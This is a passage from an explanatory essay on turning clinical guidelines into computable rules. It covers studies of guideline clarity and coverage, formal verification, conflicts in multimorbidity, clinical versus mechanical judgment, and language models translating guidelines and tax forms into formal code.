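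The tests come from a 31-item questionnaire for people who write or adopt guidelines, which Shiffman, Dixon and colleagues (2005) developed in *The GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA)*. They tried it on a draft guideline about fluid in the middle ear, a common problem in children. The draft told doctors to document certain findings during the "initial assessment" of the child, but a family doctor may see the same child many times, so it wasn't clear which visit was the initial one. Elsewhere the draft asked for the findings at every visit. The published version asked for them "at each assessment", which removed both the ambiguity and the inconsistency. The reviewers also objected to "academic risk", "when necessary" and "individualized management", and the guideline's writers clarified all three.

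Both tests are about whether human readers would do the same thing. Shiffman and colleagues put computability in a separate, optional part of the questionnaire. Decidability is still close to a precondition for encoding a guideline faithfully. If doctors disagree about which patients are "frail", a programmer who defines the term is taking a side.

Much of STOPP and START is not very clear, even though experts wrote the lists to be explicit. In *Evaluation of clarity of the STOPP/START criteria for clinical applicability*, Sallevelt, Huibers and colleagues (2020) had two trainees, one in geriatric medicine and one in hospital pharmacy, rate how clearly each of the 114 criteria words its condition and its action. The trainees scored them from 1 to 7, as if they were less experienced colleagues. The researchers converted each pair of scores to a percentage, from 0% for two 1s to 100% for two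 7s, and counted anything above 67.7% as high clarity. Only 38 conditions (33%) and 35 actions (31%) scored that high.

The metformin condition scored 100%, because it gives a number and a unit. "Severe hypertension or severe heart failure" scored 33%. Among the actions, "first-generation antihistamines" scored 17%, because a junior doctor may have to look up which drugs belong to that group. The ratings therefore depend on the imagined reader as well as the text. A senior geriatrician presumably wouldn't have to look the drugs up, and Sallevelt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experienced doctors and pharmacists applied the criteria fairly consistently.

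### What the coverage figures measure

*The Yale Guideline Recommendation Corpus* (Hussain, Michel and Shiffman, 2009) is the broadest survey of how guidelines are written. It examined a representative sample of 1,275 recommendations from the National Guideline Clearinghouse, then the main American database of guidelines, and found considerable inconsistency in their wording and in how guideline writers reported their strength. According to a later summary by the US Institute of Medicine, nearly a third of the recommendations did not present an action that anyone could execute, and more than half did not state their strength. These figures describe guidelines from before 2009, and many organisations have since adopted stricter writing rules.

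Dennstädt, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) examined conditions in much more detail in *A CDE-based data structure for radiotherapeutic decision-making in breast cancer*. In the written procedures of the radiotherapy department at a hospital in St. Gallen, Switzerland, they found 31 criteria that doctors there use to decide on treatment, such as age, tumour size and the number of affected lymph nodes. They turned these criteria into 46 standard questions with fixed answers or numerical values, then checked whether the same questions could capture the criteria in six American guidelines on breast cancer.

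The guidelines contained 90 recommendations with at least one criterion and 216 criteria in all. The Swiss questions could represent 151 of the criteria (70%). However, a program needs every criterion in a recommendation to determine whether the recommendation applies, and the questions could represent all the criteria for only 52 of the 90 recommendations (58%).

The 65 failures had different causes. The questions covered 53 of 56 criteria in the guideline on irradiating part of the breast, but only 25 of 52 in the one on hereditary breast cancer, a special situation that the Swiss procedures didn't fully address. Adding questions would cover many of the missing criteria, but it wouldn't be enough for those that the guidelines don't define, such as "tumor characteristics", "patient anatomy" and "comorbidities" (other diseases the patient has). Dennstädt and colleagues think that even these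 could be defined with enough effort, and mention that the US National Cancer Institute has done it for comorbidities. They are less hopeful about "high risk of complications". Their 70% therefore understates how many of the conditions a larger set of questions could represent. They didn't check whether a computer could also represent the recommended actions.

STOPP and START have been tested in the most varied ways. *Potentially inappropriate prescribing in polymedicated older adults with atrial fibrillation and multimorbidity* used the algorithms of Huibers and colleagues on Swedish national registers and could apply 52 of the 80 STOPP criteria and 20 of the 34 START criteria, after several assumptions and adjustments. *Use of an Electronic Clinical Decision Support System in Primary Care* cites an estimate that 67% of STOPP criteria require additional clinical information, compared with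 31% of the Beers criteria, an American list with the same purpose. Even a rule about how long a patient has been on a drug can be difficult to apply, and the same study had trouble detecting patients who had taken a type of stomach medicine for more than eight weeks.

Price, Davies and colleagues (2017), in *Applying STOPP Guidelines in Primary Care Through Electronic Medical Record Decision Support*, turned 40 STOPP rules into working alerts in the software of Canadian family doctors. The first version of STOPP had 65 rules. Some of the other 25 were left out because version 2 had dropped them. Others needed a feature that the software lacked, such as adding up the lengths of several prescriptions or comparing a dose with a limit.

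Price and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 28 doctors in eight practices. Over 16 weeks, the share of potentially inappropriate prescriptions went from 4.0% to 4.1% in the practices with the alerts and from 2.6% to 2.7% in those without. The rules worked as written, but the doctors' records often lacked the data the rules needed.

| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| STOPP and START criteria with a clearly worded condition | 38 of 114 (33%) |
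| STOPP and START criteria with a clearly worded action | 35 of 114 (31%) |
| STOPP criteria that worked on Swedish register data | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| START criteria that worked on Swedish register data | 20 of 34 (59%) |
| Criteria in US breast cancer guidelines that fitted a Swiss hospital's questions | 151 of 216 (70%) |
| Recommendations in those guidelines whose criteria all fitted | 52 of 90 (58%) |

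These figures measure different things, so their average, a bit over half, is not an estimate of how much of a guideline computers can execute. The first two rows are about wording, the next two about what Swedish authorities happen to record, and the last two about the overlap between one hospital's habits and a set of foreign guidelines.

A guideline criterion can be clearly written and still be impossible to apply to the available data. Sallevelt and colleagues rated both vaccine criteria in START as clear in condition and action, which only two other START criteria achieved, but neither could be applied to the Swedish data. By contrast, "first-generation antihistamines" got one of the lowest scores for clarity, but a programmer can handle it by entering a list of drugs once.

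None of these figures is weighted by how many patients a rule affects, so they have the same weakness as counts of vague clauses in statutes. For example, the first criterion in STOPP is any drug that a doctor has prescribed without an evidence-based reason. It counts as one of 80, although it applies to every prescription and a computer would need the doctor's reason for each one.

### Two attempts at whole systems

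Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, has explored publishing them in computable form. *Modelling clinical narrative as computable knowledge*, by Scott, Heigl and colleagues, describes the first phase, from 2022 to 2023. Volunteers from industry, universities and clinical practice worked on the glucose control and medication sections of the guideline on type 2 diabetes in adults. They chose this guideline because it is important and only moderately complex.

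At a first meeting, 18 people split into clinical and technical teams. The technical teams tried to write the drug recommendations directly in CQL and a notation for business processes, but produced only fragments. One difficulty was the guideline's diagram summarizing which drug to choose when. The team concluded that this diagram, which looks like a flowchart, was "more of a psychological model than a strictly logical model", since it seemed to show how a doctor thinks about the problem rather than a complete sequence of steps.

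The team then aimed for something less ambitious, a precise description of users, data and decisions that doesn't depend on any programming language. They borrowed the method from the World Health Organization and limited the example to the first prescription of a diabetes drug. They also sorted the guideline's terms into those a computer could handle alone, those that also needed a clinician's input, and those that were purely clinical. "Stable" and "unstable" diabetes went into the first category, because the team thought known ranges of HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the past few months, could define them. But the guideline also includes an instruction to "discuss and agree" an individual HbA1c target with each patient. The logic didn't cover that discussion, though a program can store the agreed target and check later results against it. In *2023 MCBK global meeting*,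 the team judged that further work was needed to demonstrate real-world utility.

Lichtner, Spies and colleagues in Germany had an easier time with a narrower task. Their software, described in *Automated Monitoring of Adherence to Evidenced-Based Clinical Guideline Recommendations* (2023), checks patient records to see whether a recommendation applies and, if so, whether staff have followed it. Five intensive-care doctors mapped out how they would do this by hand, then concluded with a software architect that a computer could take over nearly every step. The doctors insisted on seeing the raw data behind each result because records contain errors.

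The prototype ran on anonymised data from the Charité hospital in Berlin, using one recommendation about treating severe COVID-19. This shows that the design can work, but doesn't measure how much of a guideline it can cover. Lichtner and colleagues deliberately chose a kind of recommendation that suits a computer, one based on clinical trials. Guideline developers normally define the patients and the treatment for these recommendations before reviewing the evidence, so the condition and the action are already separate and fairly precise.

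### Checking a guideline for faults

Once a guideline is in a formal language, software can check it for faults before it is used on any patient. Suppose an author writes that doctors should continue metformin if eGFR is above 45, review it if eGFR is below 45, and stop it if eGFR is below 30. A solver finds gaps by searching for a value that meets none of the conditions, which here is exactly 45. It finds conflicts by searching for a value that meets more than one, such as 25, at which the doctor should both review the drug and stop it. The author needs to fix the gap. The overlap may be harmless if everyone understands that "stop" overrides "review", and the author can make that explicit by marking an exception, as a Catala programmer would.

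Real guidelines are harder to check because treatment takes time. The best-known attempt is Protocure, a European project of the 2000s. Its researchers took an American guideline on jaundice in newborn babies and a Dutch one on type 2 diabetes, rewrote them in Asbru, and translated the result into the logic of KIV, a theorem prover that a person guides through each proof. Jaundice comes from a build-up of bilirubin, a yellow substance that can damage a baby's brain, and the usual treatment is to place the baby under special lamps. A property that one might want to prove about such a guideline is

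□ (bilirubin keeps rising under the lamps → ◇ the baby gets a stronger treatment)

where □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". If the proof fails, there may be a path through the guideline on which a baby gets worse and nothing changes.

Annette ten Teije, Mar Marcos and colleagues published the main account of the project in 2006. They proved some of the desired properties and found ambiguities and omissions in both guidelines. A panel of medical experts judged the problems serious. The researchers found some of the faults while translating the text, before they attempted any proof. Merigoux's team similarly found errors in French benefit rules by encoding them.

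Proving that a treatment achieves its purpose requires facts that guidelines usually leave out because doctors already know them. For the diabetes guideline, Arjen Hommersom, Peter Lucas and colleagues added a simple logical description of how the body regulates glucose and what each type of drug does. They could then prove in KIV that the recommended sequence of treatments eventually brings blood glucose under control. The result depends on that description, which assumes, for instance, that the drugs work as expected. A doctor treating a patient would have to measure whether they had.

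Later researchers made more use of model checking, in which software explores every state that a system can reach. It needs less human guidance than a theorem prover and produces a counterexample when a property fails. But the number of states grows very quickly, so the modeller usually has to replace measurements with a few ranges, such as "low" and "normal". In 2010 Alessio Bottrighi, Laura Giordano and colleagues connected SPIN, a widely used model checker, to a system for computerised guidelines and tried it on a stroke guideline. They could check general properties of the guideline and practical ones, such as whether a hospital with limited equipment could follow it.

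*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies that tested ways to automate guideline production. Twenty-six dealt with encoding, including some that checked the logic for anomalies, impossible timings or missing cases. According to the review, these checks found inconsistencies and gaps that human reviewers had missed. But none of the 47 studies demonstrated a validated system that took a working guideline programme from finding evidence through to encoding and evaluating recommendations. Guideline verification seems to have remained mostly a research activity, even though it is most effective at finding the faults that committees are most likely to miss.

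Even a guideline with no gaps or contradictions can give poor advice, like the old American rule on metformin.

### When vague wording is honest

Most people who want computable guidelines advise authors to be specific. *Beyond the threshold*, for example, recommends giving a blood pressure value instead of writing "if the patient's blood pressure is high". There is some evidence that specificity also helps doctors. According to *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, Dutch family doctors followed clear recommendations 67% of the time and vague ones 35% of the time. The clear recommendations may have concerned easier tasks, but in an experiment with written cases of back pain, specific guidelines led to more appropriate orders for nerve and muscle tests, and fewer inappropriate ones, than vague guidelines did.

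Some vagueness is plainly an oversight, like "initial assessment" in the guideline on ears. Such oversights can remain even when authors know that someone will program what they write. *Under-specification as the source of ambiguity and vagueness* examined 34 written definitions, from nine institutions, for finding patients with a given condition in electronic records. All 34 left something unspecified.

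Michaels observes that guidelines may also be vague where the scientific evidence doesn't directly support the recommendation. Suppose a committee wants doctors to check patients on a new drug regularly, but no trial has compared monthly checks with quarterly ones. "Every four weeks, or sooner if necessary" would be hard to program because "necessary" is undefined. "Every 28 days" would be easy, but the number would be a guess, and once it was in the software, a doctor who saw a stable patient after 35 days would appear to have broken a rule. *Evidence-informed language* makes a similar point about weak recommendations and expresses doubt that better wording alone can solve the problem. It suggests describing the kinds of patient in whom a treatment might work best. This would help a doctor, but a program would still need a way to determine how closely a patient matches the description.

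Guideline authors can be precise about how uncertain they are. NICE's *Writing recommendations* tells them to use "offer" when the evidence is strong and "consider" when it is less certain. An encoder can preserve this difference by attaching a strength to each rule or, in PROforma, by entering weak evidence as one argument among several. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) use language models to translate the guidelines, and they also have to decide what the program should do when a recommendation says "consider".

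Software can display a guideline's suggestion more easily than it can check whether a doctor followed it. If the instruction is to "offer" a drug, monitoring software can look for a prescription or a recorded refusal. If the instruction is to "consider" the drug, a doctor who thinks about it briefly and decides against it has complied, but the record may look the same as that of a doctor who never thought about it.

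## What does clinical judgment do that guidelines leave out?

A guideline on type 2 diabetes becomes useful once someone has worked out that the patient has type 2 diabetes and that it is the problem to treat today. In *Clinical Judgment and Computers*, Blois (1980) tried to separate the parts of medical care that a computer could perform from those that need judgment. Blois thought the most important question was "Where must we use human beings?"

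*Will Artificial Intelligence Translate Big Data Into Improved Medical Care* (Zeng-Treitler and Nelson, 2019) explains Blois's answer as a path between two points. At Point A, a new patient arrives, perhaps complaining of tiredness, and almost anything could matter, including a new baby, a low blood count or a failing heart. The doctor chooses what to ask and which answers to pursue until the problem has narrowed to something like iron deficiency. The problem is then near Point B, where a computer can do well, for instance at calculating a dose. Nelson, a doctor who worked with Blois, adds that the difficulty at Point A is deciding which facts are relevant.

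The early history of diagnostic software fits this account. Research began in the 1960s with high hopes, but *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987) found that few programs, if any, had an active role in advising doctors. Language models have made the evidence less clear. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston to two experienced physicians and to OpenAI's o1, which newer models have since replaced. Two other physicians scored the resulting lists of possible diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. The table gives the share of cases in which a list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

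| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, where Blois would have expected a computer to do worst. However, the model and the physicians all worked from text, so someone at the hospital had already talked to the patient and decided what to write down. Another 2026 study, by Arya Rao and colleagues, tested 21 language models and found a pattern closer to what Blois would have expected. According to Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, all of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but often failed to produce a good list of possible diagnoses earlier on.

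Computers can therefore do some of the narrowing now, though nobody has written it down as rules. A trained model isn't a specification, so o1's success gives a guideline committee nothing to add to its text. What guidelines leave out is easier to see in patients whose diagnoses are already known.

### One patient, five guidelines

Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, applied the American guidelines of the time to an imaginary 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, all of moderate severity. They kept her treatment as simple and cheap as the guidelines allowed by choosing generic drugs and, where possible, drugs that treat more than one of her diseases.

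She would still take 12 drugs, in 19 doses at five different times of day, costing $406 a month. She would also have 14 other things to do, such as following a diet and exercising. Some of the advice conflicts. The osteoporosis guideline recommends weight-bearing exercise, but the diabetes guideline warns that she may need to avoid it if diabetes has damaged the nerves in her legs. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* identifies two conflicts between drugs and diseases in her case: anti-inflammatory painkillers for her joints could raise her blood pressure, and hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood-pressure drug, could raise her blood glucose.

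A program that followed all five guidelines exactly would produce this regimen. A doctor would probably drop some of it, but the guidelines give little help in choosing what to drop. Boyd and colleagues reviewed nine guidelines, including the five they applied, and none discussed the burden that a full treatment plan puts on a patient. Patients with several conditions account for about eight in ten primary care consultations, according to *Coping with complexity* (Treadwell, 2015).

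Committees can't write a guideline for every combination of diseases. Twenty chronic diseases form 190 pairs and 15,504 groups of five, and few of those groups will ever have their own clinical trial. *Canadian guidelines for clinical practice* examined 16 guidelines and found that 15 gave specific advice for patients with one additional disease, but only three gave any for patients with two additional diseases.

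### Merging guidelines by machine

Software can at least find the conflicts between recommendations. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) analyzed 12 Chinese guidelines that cover SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that doctors also use to protect the kidneys. A language model turned each recommendation into a rule with a condition and an action, and an expert corrected the roughly one in five that were wrong. A solver then searched for pairs of rules that could apply to the same patient but gave incompatible advice.

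| How the two conditions relate | Conflicting pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They overlap in some patients | 2,442 | Recommend the drug in diabetes with an eGFR of 30–45; don't give it to patients with symptoms of low blood pressure |
| One falls within the other | 115 | Avoid metformin below an eGFR of 45; it is contraindicated below 30 |
| They are identical | 37 | Below an eGFR of 15 or on dialysis, continue the drug; in the same patients, stop it |

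Nearly all the conflicts are in the first row, so a committee that checked only its own guideline would miss most of them. But the table counts pairs of rules, and some pairs may affect hardly anyone. Many of the conflicts are also easy to resolve, because a warning against a drug usually outranks a recommendation to use it. The solver can't decide the remaining cases, in which protecting the kidneys must be weighed against some other risk, and Xie and Du's system flags those for a clinician.

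Čyras and Oliveira (2019), in *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation*, resolve conflicts between clinical recommendations with an argumentation framework related to those used for legal disputes. In their example, one recommendation favours aspirin because it reduces clotting, and another opposes it because it can cause bleeding in the stomach or gut. The patient already has such bleeding, and no alternative drug is available. If the patient prefers to take aspirin, the program recommends it. If the patient has no preference and the clinician considers avoiding bleeding more important than reducing clotting, the program recommends against it.

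The program infers correctly in both cases, but the ranking that determines the answer is an input, as it was in the dispute over John's bicycle. Čyras and Oliveira say the ranking should come from a discussion between patient and doctor.

Existing merging methods also have technical gaps. In *A community-of-practice-based evaluation methodology for knowledge intensive computational methods*, Van Woensel, Tu and colleagues (2023) had six research groups apply their own methods to shared cases, and concluded that none offered a comprehensive solution. In *Evaluating the TMR Model for Multimorbidity Decision Support*, Grgurić, ten Teije and van Harmelen (2024) tested a seventh method, which Čyras and Oliveira had built on. It was one of the few that could detect harmful interactions automatically, but it was weak at reasoning about timing and dosage. Better software could presumably fix that,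 since times and doses are numbers.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

A recommendation can be easy to execute even when nobody knows whether it works. Many guideline committees use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and each recommendation as strong or conditional. A strong recommendation means the committee is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms. GRADE guidance discourages strong recommendations when the evidence is of low or very low certainty, but allows them in five kinds of situation, such as when a treatment might help patients with a life-threatening illness.

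Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, examined eight Irish national guidelines that use GRADE. Of their 151 strong recommendations, 96 (64%) had weak support: 60 rested on very low certainty evidence, 18 on low certainty evidence and 18 on no studies. The researchers thought that 55 of the 78 with some evidence fitted one of the exceptions in which GRADE allows a strong recommendation despite weak evidence, although none of the guidelines included this justification. Most of the other 23 were about local procedure, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task.

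Half of the Irish guidelines concern emergencies, where trials are difficult and waiting can be fatal, so the 64% may not be typical. American guidelines on heart disease and cancer have a lower share of strong recommendations on low-quality evidence, but less justification for them. In *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) found 232 such recommendations in the heart guidelines and 122 in the cancer guidelines. They judged that 206 of the heart recommendations and 82 of the cancer recommendations met none of GRADE's exceptions.

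Two of the Irish guidelines cover early-warning scores, which add up points for measurements such as pulse and breathing rate to identify patients who are getting worse. These scores are among the easiest things in medicine to program, yet every strong recommendation in both guidelines rested on evidence of low or very low certainty, or had no studies behind it. A doctor therefore can't tell how much of a guideline to trust from how much of it a computer can execute.

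Someone also has to produce the certainty ratings. Lin, Di and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, built an AI system that helps experts write guidelines and tested it on 12 questions from NICE's guidelines on eye disease. With a specialist checking its work, its certainty ratings matched NICE's 86% of the time. Without the specialist or the software's own cross-checks, they matched 69% of the time. Matching NICE isn't quite the same as being right, since a committee's ratings also depend on judgment, for example about how seriously a flaw in a trial could have biased the result.

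### What the patient decides

A conditional recommendation usually means that the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain or close. The Irish guidelines had 51 conditional recommendations. More studies can reduce the uncertainty, but people who agree about every probability may still make different choices. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* gives the example that radiation for prostate cancer can cause urinary incontinence. One patient may accept that risk for a better chance of survival, while another cares more about quality of life.

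Suppose that radiation raises the chance of being alive in ten years from 92% to 95%, and leaves 10% of patients incontinent. Let *v* be how bad a patient considers incontinence, on a scale where 0 is no harm and 1 is as bad as dying within the ten years. Ignoring everything else, radiation is worthwhile for that patient if

0.03 > 0.10 × *v*,

which means if *v* is below 0.3. A computer can do this calculation for any patient who supplies *v*. But few people arrive with such a number in mind, and many would need to hear what living with incontinence is like before they could give one.

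A committee can instead choose a typical *v* and make a single recommendation for everyone. The committee knows the evidence better than most patients do, but its recommendation will be wrong for patients whose priorities are unusual. It may also lack probabilities for the outcomes that matter most to a patient. According to *The importance and challenges of shared decision making in older people*, trials often don't measure outcomes that many older adults put first, such as living independently.

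### Attempts to specify good care

Health systems want to pay for good care, so they have tried to define it precisely. Medicare, the US programme that mainly insures older people, adjusts doctors' pay using quality measures, such as the share of a doctor's patients with high blood pressure who have it under control. Such a measure is a formal specification of adequate treatment that a computer can check against records.

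In *ACP calls for a 'time out' to assess and revise approach* (2018), the American College of Physicians reported a review of 86 Medicare measures relevant to general internal medicine. It rated 32 (37%) as valid, 30 as not valid and 24 as uncertain. Medical Xpress (2018) adds that 19 of the 30 measures rated not valid lacked sufficient evidence. The College represents the doctors whose pay is at stake and used its own criteria, so it was not a neutral judge. But its objections are specific. One measure the review's lead author criticised sets a blood-pressure target of 140/90, but a frail patient who gets dizzy and falls at that pressure may be better off with a higher one.

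Most measures of care quality allow exceptions. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* uses the example of aspirin for heart attacks, which a doctor should withhold from a patient who is allergic to it. The usual solution is to leave such patients out of the calculation, but then the doctor gets no credit for noticing the allergy. A doctor who treated eight of ten patients correctly, including the allergic one, would score 80% if that patient were counted, but scores 78% (seven out of nine) when the patient is left out.

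Doctors who can declare their own exceptions to a quality measure could use them to excuse poor care. Stephen Persell and colleagues tested this in 2010 at a large practice in Chicago, where doctors could record a medical reason for departing from a measure. Other physicians reviewed the reasons and considered about 94% of them appropriate. Nearly all the recorded departures in that practice therefore reflected something about the patient that the measure had missed.

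Doctors who dismiss computer alerts have a much worse record. In a study published in 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined more than 150,000 medication alerts at outpatient clinics in the Boston area. Doctors overrode about half of the alerts, and reviewers judged only about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy alerts, many of which were presumably out of date or trivial, but only 12% for alerts about kidney function. A metformin rule like the one in STOPP belongs to the kidney group.

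The two studies involved different doctors and different kinds of rules, so the comparison is rough. One likely reason for the gap is the number of alerts. Nelson points out that reminders improved care in early experiments, but that doctors now get so many that they ignore useful ones. An override may reflect good judgment or a wish to move on to the next patient, and the software records both as the same click.

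### Writing a specification for each case

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests language models on 5,000 health conversations. It judges the answers by specific criteria, written by 262 physicians, rather than by general measures. There are 48,562 different criteria, such as whether an answer tells a user with certain symptoms to call an ambulance. In 2026 OpenAI added a professional version for the kinds of task that clinicians bring to a chatbot.

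These lists capture much more of what makes an answer good than a single blood-pressure target does. But physicians have to use their judgment about each conversation in advance, and the criteria for one conversation may be wrong for the next. Someone also has to decide whether an answer meets a criterion. OpenAI used a language model for this and reported that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, a modest standard because the physicians often disagreed.

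This kind of disagreement also occurs outside HealthBench. The two physicians who scored the emergency diagnoses for Brodeur and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 5 and gave the same score only 54% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51. Such disagreement limits how precise any specification can be if its authority comes from what doctors think. It also raises the possibility that some of what guidelines leave out isn't worth including.

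### When rules do better than doctors

Alan Morris, an intensive-care physician in Salt Lake City, thought that much of the variation between doctors was unnecessary. From the 1980s, he and his colleagues wrote computerised protocols for patients on ventilators, with rules detailed enough that different clinicians given the same data would do the same thing. The computer periodically took in measurements such as blood oxygen levels and gave a specific instruction, for example to change the oxygen supply by a stated amount. When clinicians rejected an instruction, the team looked at why and, if necessary, changed the rule.

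A trial published in 1999 compared these protocols with ordinary care in 200 patients with severe lung failure at ten American hospitals. Clinicians followed about 94% of the instructions. Survival did not differ significantly, but patients in the protocol group had less organ dysfunction and less lung damage from overinflation. So clinicians following a computer's instructions managed a complex, dangerous treatment hour by hour, with results at least as good as those of experienced staff giving ordinary care.

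In *Attitudes of pediatric intensive care unit physicians*, seven of 14 doctors worried that checklists and similar aids could limit reflection or judgment, and six objected to having to follow a protocol. Their worry is reasonable when a protocol is bad, but the ventilator trial suggests that clinicians will accept detailed instructions that are nearly always sensible.

The evidence on prediction is broader. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' judgment with mechanical methods, such as formulas or tables, for combining information about a person. The experts almost never did better. William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies from medicine and psychology, and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33–47% of the studies,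 while the experts were substantially better in 6–16%. The experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, which a formula might be expected to miss.

Experts make some mistakes because they reason badly about probabilities. Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, asked physicians about a woman with a breast lump whose chance of cancer was 1% before a positive X-ray. The X-ray detects 79% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 9.6% of women without cancer. Most of the physicians put her chance of cancer at about 75%. By Bayes' theorem it is

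(0.01 × 0.79) / (0.01 × 0.79 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.077,

or roughly 8%.

Experts are also inconsistent. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce (1990), in *Clinical Judgment Analysis*, describe how to fit a statistical model to a doctor's past judgments, which shows how much weight the doctor gives to each piece of information. In the simplest version, a judgment is

*J* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *e*,

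where each *x* is a fact about the patient, each *w* is its weight, and *e* is whatever the weights don't explain. If *e* were mostly insight, then leaving it out would make predictions worse. But when the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built models of this kind for 29 clinical psychologists in 1970, the models usually made slightly better diagnoses than the psychologists they copied. Much of *e* was noise, such as the effect of a bad day.

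More recent data also suggest that doctors' judgments contain a lot of noise. Brodeur and colleagues compared language models with 553 practitioners who had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test in five primary-care cases. The practitioners' answers varied much more widely than the models', even though everyone had the same information.

### What the successes have in common

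These results should lower anyone's estimate of how much good care depends on unwritten judgment. But they come mostly from tasks near Blois's Point B. In Meehl's comparison, someone has already chosen the question, the possible answers and the facts that go into the formula. Morris's computer received numbers from blood tests and the ventilator, and its goals were narrow. It didn't have to decide whether a dying patient would want to stay on the ventilator. For the woman in Boyd's example, there is no single outcome that a formula could predict and everyone would accept as the measure of success.

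Meehl also recognised that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a man goes to the cinema nearly every Friday, but this week he has broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. A programmer could add broken legs to the formula, but there will always be other rare facts that nobody thought to include. But experts tend to find exceptions too often. The doctors who overrode alerts about kidney function may well have believed that their patients were exceptions, but reviewers agreed with about one override in eight.

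## Can language models write the formal rules?

People wrote most of the encoded law and guidelines described so far by hand, including Morris's ventilator rules, and this is expensive. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) report in *Law and Order* that Direct File, the US tax agency's free filing software, took more than two years and $16 million to build. Autoformalisation, the machine translation of natural language into a formal language, could make this much cheaper. Language models can now produce plausible formal rules from almost any statute or guideline, but it is hard to check whether the rules mean the same as their source.

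### From a recommendation to a rule

Gupta and colleagues, who used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate NICE's guidance on cancer, split the work into three steps. One recommendation tells doctors to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over who have lost weight and have at least one of seven other problems, such as back pain or nausea. The model lists the medical items in the text, such as "CT" and "weight loss". It then chooses predicates to connect them, such as *have* for a symptom and *consider* for a scan. Finally, it writes the rule, shortened here:

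```
consider("CT", "urgent") :-
  age(X), X >= 60, have("weight loss"),
  1 { have("back pain"); have("nausea"); ... } 7.
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and the last line requires between one and seven of the listed problems. A solver can apply the rule to a patient's data.

The solver rejects rules with syntax errors, but it can't check whether a rule matches the guideline. If the second line had "X > 60", the rule would still run but would miss everyone aged exactly 60. One of the six worked examples in Gupta and colleagues' prompt covers this recommendation, and it contains this mistake. It also changes "weight loss" to "unexplained weight loss". The model's rule has neither mistake.

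### Tax forms

The strongest result so far comes from tax. Han and colleagues turned US federal and state tax forms and their official instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean. Each form is a set of cells. The taxpayer fills in some of them, and the rest are calculated by following instructions. One cell caps the deduction for state and local taxes in 2025. For most taxpayers the cap is $40,000, minus 30% of any income above $500,000, but never less than $10,000. Someone with an income of $550,000 who paid $30,000 in these taxes can deduct only $25,000 ($40,000 − 0.30 × $50,000).

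The system creates an empty function for each cell, and a language model fills them in by following the instructions. The system then runs the program on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, an open-source tax program, and compares every cell with the expected value. If a cell is wrong, the model rewrites that cell's function, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. The researchers test the finished program on TaxCalcBench, a separate set of returns written by accountants.

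The finished program built with GPT-6 got every test return right. GPT-6 got 66% right when it worked out the returns itself, using the instructions and web search. Some cells depend on a chain of 30 earlier calculations, and one wrong cell makes the whole return wrong. A correct program does the same arithmetic every time, but a model that works through each return afresh has many chances to make a mistake.

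The table gives the share of tax year 2025 returns with every cell correct. In self-debugging, the model revises the whole program based on how it ran, without being told which cell to fix.

| Model | No program, web search | Program written in one pass | After self-debugging | After cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | – | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
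| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of GPT-6's gain came from writing a program, since its first attempt already scored 95%. Most of the other models depended on repair, and for three of them plain self-debugging did better than the cell-by-cell method that Han and colleagues propose. Neither method was reliably better. On the forms for 2024, GPT-6's one-pass program got every return right, but its self-debugged program got only 86.3% right. On the same forms, GPT-5.5 got 72.5% right with self-debugging and 35.3% with cell-by-cell repair. It had failed to encode the line that calculates the refund, so every return with a refund was wrong even though 91% of all cells were right.

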